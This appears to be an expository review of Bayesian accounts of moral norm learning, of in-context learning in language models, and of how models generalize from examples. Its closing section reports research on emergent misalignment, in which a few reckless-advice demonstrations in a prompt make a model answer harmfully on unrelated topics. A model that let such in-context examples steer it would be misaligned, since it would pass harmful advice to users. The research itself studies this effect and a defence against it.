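Here i is the person, s is a situation and R is welfare. A person who also cares about others has the utility

U¹ᵢ(s) = (1 − γᵢ) U⁰ᵢ(s) + γᵢ Σ αᵢⱼ U⁰ⱼ(s), over every other person j

The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much person i cares about others rather than about i's own welfare, and αᵢⱼ is the weight i gives to person j. The definition is recursive because each person's utility contains other people's utilities. Applying it again makes i also care about the people j cares about.

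Instead of having the child learn a separate αᵢⱼ for every pair of people, the model derives these numbers from six principles, namely self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (between friends or neighbors, for example) and indirect reciprocity (among members of a wider cooperative community). Each person has a weight wᵖ for each principle p, and

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σ wᵢᵖ fᵖ(i, j), over every principle p that concerns other people

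where fᵖ(i, j) is 1 if the relationship between i and j falls under the principle and 0 otherwise. The extra term φᵢⱼ stands for a personal attachment that no principle explains. The weight on self fixes γ, which equals 1 minus that weight.

A workshop member might put weights of 0.4 on self, 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on the in-group and 0.1 on all people. For a sister who also belongs to the workshop, α is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and for a stranger it is 0.1. The member can give up 5 units of welfare so that someone else gains 20. If the sister gains, the member's utility changes by 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 0.6 × 20 = 5.2, so the member helps. If the stranger gains, utility changes by −2 + 1.2 = −0.8, so the member probably doesn't help. The member would help the stranger only for a gain of more than about 33 units, while 6 would be enough for the sister.

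In the model, people choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a higher β means they choose the best option more reliably. At β = 1, the member helps the stranger about 31% of the time despite the slight loss. An observer therefore can't determine the weights from a single choice, and has to use Bayes' rule to find the weights that make the observed choices probable. The observer also has to infer who has a reciprocal relationship with whom, because nobody can see these relationships directly.

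The hierarchy comes in at the level of the group. The learner assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for that person's group, and infers the average and the individual weights together:

Wᵢ ~ Normal(Wᵍ, Σᵍ)

Wᵍ is the average set of weights in group g, and Σᵍ is how much its members differ. A learner who has watched ten members of a group already has a good guess about the eleventh. Wᵍ has the same role as the belief about a place's rules in the workshop, but it concerns how much people care about one another.

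Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, each with different amounts of welfare at stake, and mostly saw its own kin and group. It quickly got close to the weights of its kin and group but remained quite uncertain about the other group. It inferred indirect reciprocity faster and with fewer errors than direct reciprocity.

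This shows that the problem is solvable, which isn't obvious given how indirect the evidence is. But the learner had two advantages that children don't have: the simulated people chose exactly as it assumed people choose, and it knew how much welfare was at stake in every decision. Also, 500 decisions is not a small number, since it averages 25 for each person in the society. The simulations had no real participants, so they can't show whether anyone learns this way.

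### Two forces that change a moral theory

Knowing other people's weights is not the same as adopting them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two forces that determine which weights the learner, L, ends up with. One is external alignment, or agreement with people the learner values. The learner chooses weights that maximize

−Σ αₗᵢ Σ (wₗᵖ − wᵢᵖ)²

where the outer sum runs over people and the inner one over principles. Disagreement with a person costs more the more the learner values that person. A child who starts out attached only to a parent copies the parent's weights. If those include a weight on the in-group, the child begins to value other members of the group, and then moves slightly toward their weights as well. With a strong attachment the child ends up with the parent's values, and with a weak one the child ends up closer to the group average.

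External alignment can spread a value that somebody already holds, but it can't produce one that goes beyond everyone's. For that the model has internal alignment, or consistency with the learner's own attachments. Here the learner maximizes

−Σ (αₗᵢ − Σ wₗᵖ fᵖ(L, i))²

The term in brackets is the gap between how much the learner actually values a person and how much the learner's principles would justify. Suppose the workshop member befriends an outsider. The member's principles justify a value of only 0.1 for this friend, but an attachment of 1 brings the actual value to 1.1. The member can shrink the gap by raising the weight on all people, which also raises the value of every other stranger. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a man escaping slavery, conflicts with the values Huck grew up with.

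They then ran the model over many generations, starting with people who cared mainly about kin and their own group. When 25% of each generation formed an attachment to a random person, impartial principles dominated after three generations. At 15% this took many generations, and at 5% little changed. When people instead formed attachments in proportion to how often they met, impartial principles took about ten generations to dominate even at 25%. With internal alignment switched off, almost nothing changed, whatever the percentage.

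A moral exemplar could also shift values within a generation through external alignment. That shift lasted, but it grew only if the exemplar kept influencing later generations, for example through stories.

In simulations that included only positive attachments, a society that began with impartial values kept them even though its members mostly became attached to people in their own groups. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a moral ratchet. An impartial person already values the in-group, so these attachments give them no reason to change their values. But in another simulation from the same paper, hatred of one person narrowed an individual's impartial values. Whether a whole society would become less impartial therefore depends on how often people come to hate someone.

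The direction of change also depends on what the learner may revise. A father whose principles conflict with his love for his gay son might widen his principles, love his son less, or decide that his son is an exception. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention all three possibilities but simulate only the first. People also live with such inconsistencies for years. The simulations therefore show that friendships across groups could widen moral concern within a few generations, depending heavily on the pattern of contact, but not that such friendships caused any actual change in attitudes.

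### The Moral Machine

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted a version of this model to judgments from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people. Each session has 13 scenarios. The characters, such as an elderly man, a doctor or a dog, may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing on a red light.

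The utilities here are simpler than in the simulations. The model describes each outcome by 18 features of those who survive, such as being young, female or a doctor, and each respondent has a weight for every feature. The difference in total weight between the two outcomes determines the probability that the respondent will have the car swerve. Respondents' weights vary around a group average, as before. The model also learns which weights are correlated, so evidence that someone values infants highly can raise the estimate of how much they value pregnant women.

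Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 respondents. They fitted the model to the first eight answers of between 4 and 128 people at a time, and used it to predict each person's other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one set of weights on the individual characters, shared by all respondents
- one set of weights on the abstract features, also shared by all
- separate feature weights for each respondent, with no group to learn from

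The hierarchical model was more accurate than these alternatives, and its accuracy rose steadily with the number of respondents. The model with separate weights couldn't improve this way because nothing it learned about one person affected its predictions for another. Eight yes-or-no answers were also too few to estimate its 18 weights. In the hierarchical model, the group average acts as a higher-level prior, filling in what a person's own answers leave open.

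The margin over separate weights overstates what the group average contributes, though, because the simpler model also lacked the links between related weights. The comparison doesn't separate the two advantages. Kim and colleagues also formed each group by drawing respondents at random from the website. The gain therefore shows that visitors to the site resemble each other enough for one person's answers to help predict another's, but not that the model can pick up the norms of a particular community. They did fit the model to 99 people from Denmark, but to illustrate the weights it infers, not to test its predictions.

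In a separate check, 1,727 American respondents took longer over scenarios where the model's prediction was close to 50%, which supports the idea that people weigh one outcome against the other. But all of these judgments concern the same kind of dilemma, and the researchers chose the 18 features themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether weights from one kind of dilemma predict judgments about another. If they did, that would be much better evidence that the weights capture a person's moral principles.

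### Rules and weights in a language model

From the same labeled cases, a learner can infer either a rule or a set of weights on people's interests. If members of a group reprimand someone for taking out a drill, they may have a rule about tools, or they may care about whoever needs the drill next. A learner who infers the rule and one who infers the weights would both call taking out the next drill forbidden, but they could disagree if nobody else needed it.

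| Change to the case | Prediction if the learner has inferred a rule | Prediction if the learner has inferred weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much more welfare is at stake | Same verdict, unless the rule has an exception | Verdict changes once the benefit outweighs the cost |
| Someone allows the outcome instead of causing it | Depends on whether the rule is act-based | Same verdict if the outcome is the same |
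| A relative benefits instead of a stranger | Same verdict, unless the rule mentions relatives | Verdict may change |
| No known rule covers the act | Depends on the closure principle | Depends on who gains and who loses |

The division isn't absolute. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe an extension in which a forbidden act subtracts a fixed amount from a person's utility, whatever its consequences. Such a person would follow the rule until the stakes became high enough. Most people probably treat rules about taking tools this way, and would forgive a member who ran out with a saw to free a trapped neighbor.

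The stakes are the easiest of these to vary when testing a language model. A researcher could put a person's choices between kin and strangers in a prompt, then ask what that person would do as the benefit to a stranger rises from 5 units to 50. If the model has inferred how much weight the person gives each recipient's welfare, its answer should switch at roughly the benefit those weights imply. It should switch at a much smaller benefit for a sister, and the model should make a reasonable guess about another member of the person's group.

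Testing for an overhypothesis requires a different prompt, one with several complete rules. One version would contain three consequence-based rules on unrelated matters, and another three act-based rules on the same matters. Both would end with a single reprimand for carrying out a drill and a question about the drill abandoned in the yard. If the language model has learned what rules in this workshop are like, it should call the abandoned drill forbidden more often in the first version. It should also do so more often after three consequence-based rules than after one.

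Omissions are labeled "forbidden" in the consequence-based prompt and "permitted" in the act-based one, so a model could pass by repeating whichever verdict is more common in its prompt. To prevent this, the researcher would have to add unrelated permitted and forbidden cases until both verdicts were equally common in each prompt.

The Moral Machine data would allow an even more direct comparison. Researchers could give a language model eight of a respondent's answers and have it predict the other five, with or without answers from other people in the same group. According to the hierarchical model, the other people's answers should improve the predictions. But a language model may have already learned a good deal about Danish attitudes in pretraining, so those answers might add little even if it could learn from them. Using an invented community whose preferences match no real country's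 would avoid that problem.

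## What it means to call in-context learning Bayesian

Suppose a language model trains on records from thousands of workshops, where people carry tools out for reasons unconnected with the rules. Half of the workshops forbid carrying out power tools, 30% forbid carrying out any tool, and 20% forbid letting any tool be outside. Among records that begin with three reprimands over power tools and continue with someone carrying out a hand saw, half end in another reprimand. Training rewards a model for giving each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs, so the best probability for a reprimand here is 0.5. A newcomer with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three rules would calculate the same probability using Bayes' rule.

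Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give a general proof. Let q(y | x, D) be the probability a model gives to verdict y on a new case x after labeled cases D. Training minimizes the average of −log q(y | x, D), and the minimum is

q*(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) × p(h | D), over every h

where h is the hidden rule or task behind the cases. The proof covers any kind of model, but it describes the best possible predictor, and an actual model may fall well short of that.

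### The argument of Xie and colleagues

The idea that in-context learning is Bayesian comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to know why a model trained on ordinary documents can learn from a list of examples. In their theory, each document has a hidden concept, such as the usual format of a short biography, and a model has to infer it to predict the text well. A prompt might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then end with "Marie Curie was". A model that infers the biography format will answer "Polish".

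But biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as the prompt does. Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still find the right concept if each example contains enough evidence to outweigh the misleading effect of the jump. The weight of every wrong concept then shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the model's top answer becomes the best one. Longer examples help because they add evidence without increasing the effect of the jump.

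The proof makes several assumptions:

- Each concept produces text through a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step.
- The language model has learned the probabilities of its training text exactly.
- The concept behind the prompt is one of those behind the training text.
- The separator between examples is not much likelier under one concept than another, and examples start roughly as text after a separator normally does.
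- No prompt is impossible under the right concept.

Natural language isn't a mixture of hidden Markov models, and no language model fits its training text exactly. The main theorem also concerns only the top answer after an unlimited number of examples, so it doesn't imply that a model will give the right probability for the hand saw after three reprimands.

Experiments in the same paper show how much the assumptions matter. Small networks trained on artificial text from five concepts learned from examples in a prompt, but failed when the prompt used a new concept. An LSTM, an older kind of network, fit held-out text slightly worse than a 12-layer transformer (the kind behind most language models), but it answered 96% of one set of prompts correctly, compared with the transformer's 81%. So fitting the text well doesn't guarantee good inference from examples. Accuracy also depended on the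 order of the examples, which shouldn't matter to a Bayesian who treats them as independent.

### Three claims

Someone who calls a language model Bayesian could mean that its answers match a posterior prediction, given stated priors and a stated likelihood, or that it predicts nearly as efficiently as a Bayesian. The loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability given to the verdict that follows. A Bayesian with equal priors on the three workshop rules gives any series of verdicts at least a third of the probability that the true rule gives it, so its total loss is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, more than that of someone who knew the rule from the start. A learner who considers all 16,777,216 ways of sorting the 24 kinds of event could have a total loss of 24 bits. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later theory with weaker assumptions and a similar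 result, in which the error is at most log(N)/τ for N hidden components and a context of length τ.

Efficiency is an average, so it can hide wrong answers. Suppose the correct probability that leaving someone else's drill outside is forbidden is 0.1, and a language model assigns it 0.9. This raises the model's expected log loss by about 2.5 bits each time the question comes up. If it comes up once in a hundred cases, the error adds only 0.025 bits to the average, even though the model has inferred the wrong kind of rule.

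Finally, they could mean that the model's internal states encode a posterior, and that the model uses it to answer. Matching a Bayesian's answers isn't enough to show this, because a table listing the correct probability for every prompt would also match them without representing any rules.

### How closely answers match

Agarwal and colleagues tested small transformers on tasks with known posteriors. In one task, each sequence used a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain equally probable, so the correct uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by about 0.003 bits on average. It couldn't have memorized the answers, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings.

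In another task, each sequence began with a description of a hidden Markov model, and the transformer had to track the hidden state. Its average error was below 0.0001 bits on sequences of its training length and about 0.03 bits on sequences 2.5 times as long. These results are strong evidence that a transformer can match a posterior when it trains on exactly that problem.

Learning a norm also involves working out what kind of rule applies. Dalal, Misra and Parekh tested this in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), using functions on 16 symbols. Half came from the set of all one-to-one functions, about 21 trillion in total, and half from a much smaller set. In one version, the smaller set contained the 2,027,025 functions that swap symbols in pairs, so that if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. As with the size principle, examples that fit both sets favor the smaller one. The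 probability that a small transformer implicitly gave to the smaller set was within 0.004 of the correct posterior on average.

In another version, the functions in the smaller set added a fixed number. The transformer did well when each token always stood for the same number. It failed when the tokens changed meaning in every sequence, even though each sequence began with a key to their meanings. Using 112 times as many parameters made almost no difference. The transformer had learned to rule out outputs that had already appeared, but it couldn't connect the key to the arithmetic needed to tell the two sets apart.

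Dalal and colleagues also gave the swapping task to five commercial models that are now old. The models' uncertainty fell as examples accumulated, and their implied posteriors moved in the right direction, but the average error in those posteriors ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measurements were rough. The prompts also specified only that the function was one-to-one, not that half of the functions swapped symbols in pairs, so even a perfect Bayesian could have started with a different prior and missed the target posteriors.

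### Looking for a posterior inside the model

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely followed that distribution. As the mean varied, the model's activations (the values a network computes at each layer) lay along a smooth curve. Moving the activations along this curve changed the predicted mean and roughly preserved the spread, while moving them in a straight line made the predictions too spread out. The model evidently holds a usable estimate of the distribution, but a posterior would also include the uncertainty of that estimate.

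A hidden Markov model allows a sharper test because two hidden states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. A posterior over the states can therefore contain more information than the next-symbol prediction. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. They trained linear probes, which estimate the correct posterior as a weighted sum of activations. For each sequence, they fitted the probe to 1,000 late positions and tested it on 4,000 others.

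At the best layer, the probes accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the posterior, depending on the model and process. Probes trained to predict shuffled or random posteriors accounted for almost none of the variation. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the posterior better than the correct next-letter probabilities did. In a third family the results were mixed, and in the fourth the posterior and the next-letter probabilities contain the same information, so a linear probe can't distinguish them.

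Balcells and colleagues also replaced the encoded posterior with a different one at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the model's predictions moved toward those the new posterior implied. Inserting a random posterior did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the models use the encoded posterior, but changing it also changes the next-letter probabilities it contains. It is therefore unresolved whether the rest of the posterior influences later predictions.

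For norms, the larger limitation is that these posteriors are over hidden states. Balcells and colleagues distinguish inferring which process produces the letters from tracking that process's current state, and they fitted their main probes after 15,000 letters, when predictions had stopped improving. Learning a workshop's rule is like inferring the process, while tracking the state is more like listening to the door to work out whether someone has a drill outside.

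Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found less support for a Bayesian account in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. Twelve open models generally approached optimal prediction as the context grew, but no single algorithm matched them on all 75 processes. Inside one model, the researchers compared how strongly the quantities that several candidate algorithms would compute affected its predictions. Statistics over the last few observations had the largest effect. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe accurately read the correct posterior from the activations. Replacing the activations didn't change the predictions accordingly, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds.

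The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study by Balcells and colleagues, typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. A posterior based on so few letters could still be close to one based on the whole sequence. Most plausibly, some models keep an approximate posterior over hidden states and use it.

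Ordinary text is harder to study this way because nobody can calculate the correct posterior for, say, how sad a story is. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Linear probes predicted the ratings from the model's activations, and changing the activations changed the ratings. The probes relate the model's internal states to its own answers rather than to the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

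### What a system computes and how

In Marr's terms, a Bayesian model describes the problem a network solves, and an account of its layers and connections describes the procedure it uses, so both can be right about the same network. Agarwal and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Both came close to the correct posterior on the hidden Markov task, but by different procedures. An LSTM also matched the posterior on the pairing task but failed on the hidden Markov task. Knowing how a network works can therefore help predict where it will stop matching a Bayesian model.

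When a language model's answers don't fit a Bayesian model, the fault may lie with either of them.

| Possible cause | Example in the workshop | A way to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Bayesian model has the wrong prior | The language model expects consequence-based rules | Ask about the abandoned drill before giving any labeled cases |
| It assumes the wrong kind of sampling | The language model assumes someone chose which tools to ask about | State how the cases were picked |
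| It lacks a hypothesis | The language model suspects a rule against noisy tools | Ask about a noisy hand tool and a quiet power tool |
| The language model misses a relevant feature | It doesn't recognize a brand name as a power tool | Say which tools have motors |
| The written answer differs from the model's probabilities | It reasons its way to a different verdict | Compare the answer with its next-token probabilities |
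| The language model weighs evidence badly | Further reprimands have no effect | Test this after checking the other causes |

A model's accuracy can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured from next-token probabilities or from the answer the model writes after reasoning. On the swapping task, GPT-4o's next-token probabilities favored the correct output 21.4% of the time. When Dalal and colleagues told it to think step by step, it was right 9.0% of the time, close to chance.

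Allowing so many possible explanations could make the Bayesian account impossible to refute. With the three workshop rules, any pair of answers about the hand saw and the abandoned drill will fit some prior, as long as the drill is rated no more likely to be forbidden than the saw. A single prompt is therefore a very weak test. A better test is to fix the prior and then check how the answers change as labeled cases are added.

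### Where the hypotheses come from

Even perfect updating wouldn't explain how a learner came to have its hypotheses. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) illustrates this with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of someone looking at a cloth by candlelight. The person revises the probabilities that the cloth is green, blue or violet, but this doesn't explain how they acquired the idea of green. Wu focuses mainly on how people come to understand causes, but nativists make a similar complaint about Nichols's hypotheses, which already contain concepts such as intention.

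The best reply is that the hypotheses themselves can be learned too. Hierarchical models learn what kinds of rule to expect, and Wu discusses a causal model by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum in which an initially meaningless symbol comes to stand for an intervention. For language models, the obvious source of hypotheses is pretraining. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by recombining parts of familiar ones. A rule about ribbons on an invented island could be such a combination.

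Wu accepts that these models really learn, but points out that each of them starts with some material that already has meaning. How a language model gets its concepts from pretraining is also unsettled, and *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists it as a key challenge. The objection undermines the further step from good updating to understanding, but none of the three claims, since a model can match, predict or encode a posterior wherever its hypotheses come from. A model that learns from text alone gets its evidence about injury and blame through other people's reports, and Bayes' rule can't settle whether those reports are enough for it to understand either one.

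### What each claim requires for a moral rule

Suppose a prompt describes a community that has condemned three people, each for injuring another member. The rule might be "do not injure a member", "do not injure anyone" or "do not let anyone be injured", which are nested like the workshop rules. The questions would have to be about what the community forbids, because a language model will probably say that injuring an outsider is wrong regardless of the examples.

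To show that the model's answers match a posterior prediction, a researcher would, before seeing any answers, state the priors and how the cases were picked. The researcher would then compare the model's probabilities with the predicted ones after one, two and three condemnations. The questions would have to include injuries to outsiders and failures to prevent an injury, because all three rules give the same answer about injuring members.

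Testing for efficiency requires many communities whose rules are drawn at known frequencies, so that the researcher can calculate the lowest achievable loss. Nobody knows these frequencies for actual moral rules, so the researcher would have to invent the communities. The researcher should also report the loss for omissions separately, in case they are too rare to affect the average.

Testing whether a language model has an internal posterior requires probing for the probability of each rule as well as for the next verdict. For example, the posteriors on the three rules, from narrowest to widest, could be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, or they could be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both give a probability of 0.5 that injuring an outsider is forbidden, but the probability that failing to prevent an injury is forbidden is 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. If the model encodes and uses the posterior, a probe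 should distinguish its internal states in these two cases before either question appears in the prompt. Replacing one state with the other should then change the answer about failing to prevent an injury but not the answer about injuring an outsider.

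## How broadly language models extend a few examples

Generalization breadth is how far a learner extends an inferred rule beyond its examples. Researchers have mostly measured it in language models using examples that are numbers rather than norms. Padmanabhan and colleagues made the fullest comparison with people, testing whether models narrow their guesses as they see more examples, as the size principle predicts.

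Padmanabhan and colleagues took the human answers in their number game from a public dataset that Bigelow and Piantadosi released in 2016. Each of the 606 participants saw between one and four numbers from a computer program and judged whether the program would produce some other number up to 100. The dataset has 255 sets of examples, with about 12 people judging each number for each set. Padmanabhan and colleagues kept the 146 sets that fit at least two of 33 candidate rules, such as even numbers or powers of two, and used the majority answer.

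The city game used 500 well-known cities and 18 rules, such as European cities, capitals, and cities with more than ten million people. The researchers wrote 50 lists of four cities and also used the first one, two and three cities of each list. This makes the effect of an added example easier to see than in the number game, where the longer sets don't build on the shorter ones.

Five models played both games: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers used three prompts:

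- a plain prompt, with the examples and a yes-or-no question about a new item
- a worked prompt, which first gave a few solved problems whose answers named a rule and applied it
- a property prompt, which first listed the properties of the examples and of the new item, such as that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two

All three described a program producing the values, so strong sampling was the natural reading. Weak sampling therefore does little to justify a model's failure to narrow its generalizations.

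### Measuring the preference for small rules

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each system's yes answers with every rule that fit the examples, using a standard score called F1:

F1 = 2 × (yes answers that the rule covers) / (all yes answers + all items that the rule covers)

A score of 1 means the yes answers are exactly the items the rule covers. Two figures come from these scores: how often the smallest fitting rule was the best match, and how good that match was. If a system follows the size principle, both figures should be higher with more examples.

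A system that always says yes does badly on both measures. After 16 and 32, it scores 0.13 for the seven powers of two and 0.67 for even numbers, so it appears to prefer the wide rule. A system that says yes only to the examples does surprisingly well, though it never generalizes. Its best match is always the smallest rule, and its score for powers of two rises from 0.25 with one example to 0.73 with four. The researchers included always-yes and random baselines but not an examples-only one, so their two measures are best read together with how often each system said yes.

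| Model | Plain prompt | Worked prompt | Property prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |

The table gives the share of yes answers in the number game. People said yes 24% of the time and the Bayesian model 12%.

With the plain prompt, the models mostly scored no better than the baselines, and their preference for the smallest rule usually didn't grow with more examples. GPT-4o improved slightly at three and four examples. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest a general tendency to say yes as an explanation. This fits Llama-3-8B well. It also fits GPT-4o on the cities, where GPT-4o said yes 85% of the time, compared with 23% for the Bayesian model. It doesn't fit GPT-3.5, which rejected nearly every number.

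The property prompt changed GPT-4o's answers the most. Its answers about numbers came close to people's on both measures, and it answered yes about as often as they did. Llama-3-8B also answered yes at nearly the human rate, but its answers followed the smallest rule much less consistently. GPT-3.5's answers strongly favored the smallest rule but didn't match it much better as examples accumulated. It answered yes for only 7% of the numbers, so it may have accepted little beyond the examples.

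### Knowing, recalling and weighing

To narrow correctly, a learner has to know which properties the examples have, bring the relevant rules to mind, and weigh those rules by size. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested knowledge of the properties separately, with questions such as whether 2 is even. GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.98 on the properties of single numbers, compared with 0.38 for Mistral-7B. All five models scored at least 0.81 on cities. GPT-4o could therefore identify almost all the relevant properties of numbers, but it still hardly narrowed with the plain prompt. It did narrow when the prompt listed the properties, and also with the worked prompt, which showed how to look for a rule without listing the properties.

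This suggests that its main difficulty was coming up with the rules. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, also find key bottlenecks in generating hypotheses. On the problems they tested, a system that used a language model to search through candidate rules did about as well as people, while one that wrote a program directly did notably worse.

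It is less clear whether GPT-4o then weighed the rules by size. It could have said yes whenever the new number had every property that the examples shared. For the examples 16 and 32, four of the 33 rules fit: powers of two (7 numbers), multiples of 8 (12), multiples of 4 (25) and even numbers (50). With equal priors, the size principle gives them posteriors of about 0.70, 0.24, 0.05 and 0.01. The probability that the program also produces 2 is 0.71, since 2 is a power of two and even. A model that requires every shared property would reject 2, because it is not a multiple of 8. Both methods reject 24, which has a probability of 0.30 under the size principle and is not a power of two. Averages over all 100 numbers can easily hide the few cases where the methods disagree.

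A language model might also generalize without considering separate rules. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models lists of four words from categories such as birds or prime numbers. They measured how the list changed a model's internal representation of the last word, and tried to predict this change from the average of the four words' initial representations. A single linear transformation of this average, which strengthens some features and weakens others, achieved more than 80% of the best possible accuracy at most layers. It also worked, though less well, on categories they had not used to fit it.

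In their account, the model has already learned which features usually matter when things have something in common, so it doesn't need to search through possible rules. That would explain how a model can find a shared category quickly, but it wouldn't by itself explain the size principle, because an average doesn't show how many examples went into it. Three nearly identical power tools have almost the same average as one. The categories were also familiar, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that more flexible cases may work differently.

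### Later models and the same numbers

The five models in the number and city games are old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, repeated the number game with o1-mini, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They used all 255 sets and asked every question ten times. o1-mini made the opposite mistake to Llama-3-8B. After seeing only one number (15, 10 or 43), it accepted almost no others, while people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that followed a rule, such as multiples of 5. By four examples, its answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's as people's were.

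Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version came closest to each set of answers. They measured distance on a scale from 0, for identical answers, to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighs rules by size, with a fitted prior | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the size of rules | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
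| Ignores priors and uses the smallest rule that fits | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version of the Bayesian model that best matches o1-mini ignores priors and picks the smallest rule that fits the examples. The candidate rules included every range of numbers, even those containing a single number, so when the only example is 15, it picks "15 and nothing else". Like o1-mini, this version does not generalize from one example.

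Ignoring size barely worsened the fit to people's judgments, so these data are good evidence that people average over several rules but weak evidence that they follow the size principle. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found broader support by analyzing which shared features make two things seem similar. Features that fewer things have counted for more in 36 of 37 datasets, as the principle predicts, but the strength of the effect varied greatly and they could not identify why. They also cite an argument by Navarro and Perfors that the same pattern can arise without random sampling if people learn features that group similar things together.

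Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *CogGym*, giving 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 the materials from 258 experiments on people, including the number game. One item asked whether a program that had produced 15, 39 and 35 would also produce 41. Only two of the 11 people who saw it said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, with the explanation that all the numbers were odd.

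The range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers, half as many as there are odd numbers up to 100, so after three examples the size principle favors the range by 8 to 1. The models must have started with a much stronger preference for arithmetical rules, or else settled on the first neat rule they found. Wu and colleagues chose this item to illustrate severe disagreement, so it isn't typical. Across the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's, compared with 93% for the human reliability estimate. Larger models generally matched people more closely.

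Reasoning doesn't reliably help models infer rules from examples. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), eight models had to infer the rules of altered card, dice and chess games. On one hidden chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25%. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), some other older models learned logical rules from examples about as accurately as people, although equal accuracy doesn't show that they learned the same rules.

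All of these models have since been overtaken. The range of their errors is probably the most useful finding to carry over. Llama-3-8B accepted far too much, o1-mini accepted almost nothing beyond a single example, and three leading models of early 2026 agreed on a rule that most people doubted.

### When narrow bad examples spread

Some models given examples of bad conduct on one subject also behave badly on very different subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first found it after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Afonin and colleagues later showed that examples in a prompt can have the same effect. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritize the context made the misalignment worse.

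Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the effect of harmful text from the effect of how a prompt presents it. Each prompt contained eight harmful answers, all giving reckless advice on one subject, either money or extreme sports. The answers were presented either as demonstrations of how an assistant responds or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and a second model judged whether each answer was misaligned. The researchers repeated this with ten different sets of harmful answers on each subject.

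Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often with the demonstrations than with the documents, by 30.0 percentage points for money and 31.6 points for sports. The documents had almost no effect. The gap was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical danger, medicine or crime, so the effect wasn't limited to bad advice on neighboring subjects. Human raters who didn't know which version they were judging found a similar gap.

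How the documents were presented mattered because it indicated whether the model should continue the behavior. When the researchers asked it to continue the documents' style and attitude, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request had no effect when the documents contained safe advice, so the increase required both harmful examples and the request.

The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. For the Gemini model, a system message that marked the examples as untrusted evidence removed the effect in every case the researchers tested.

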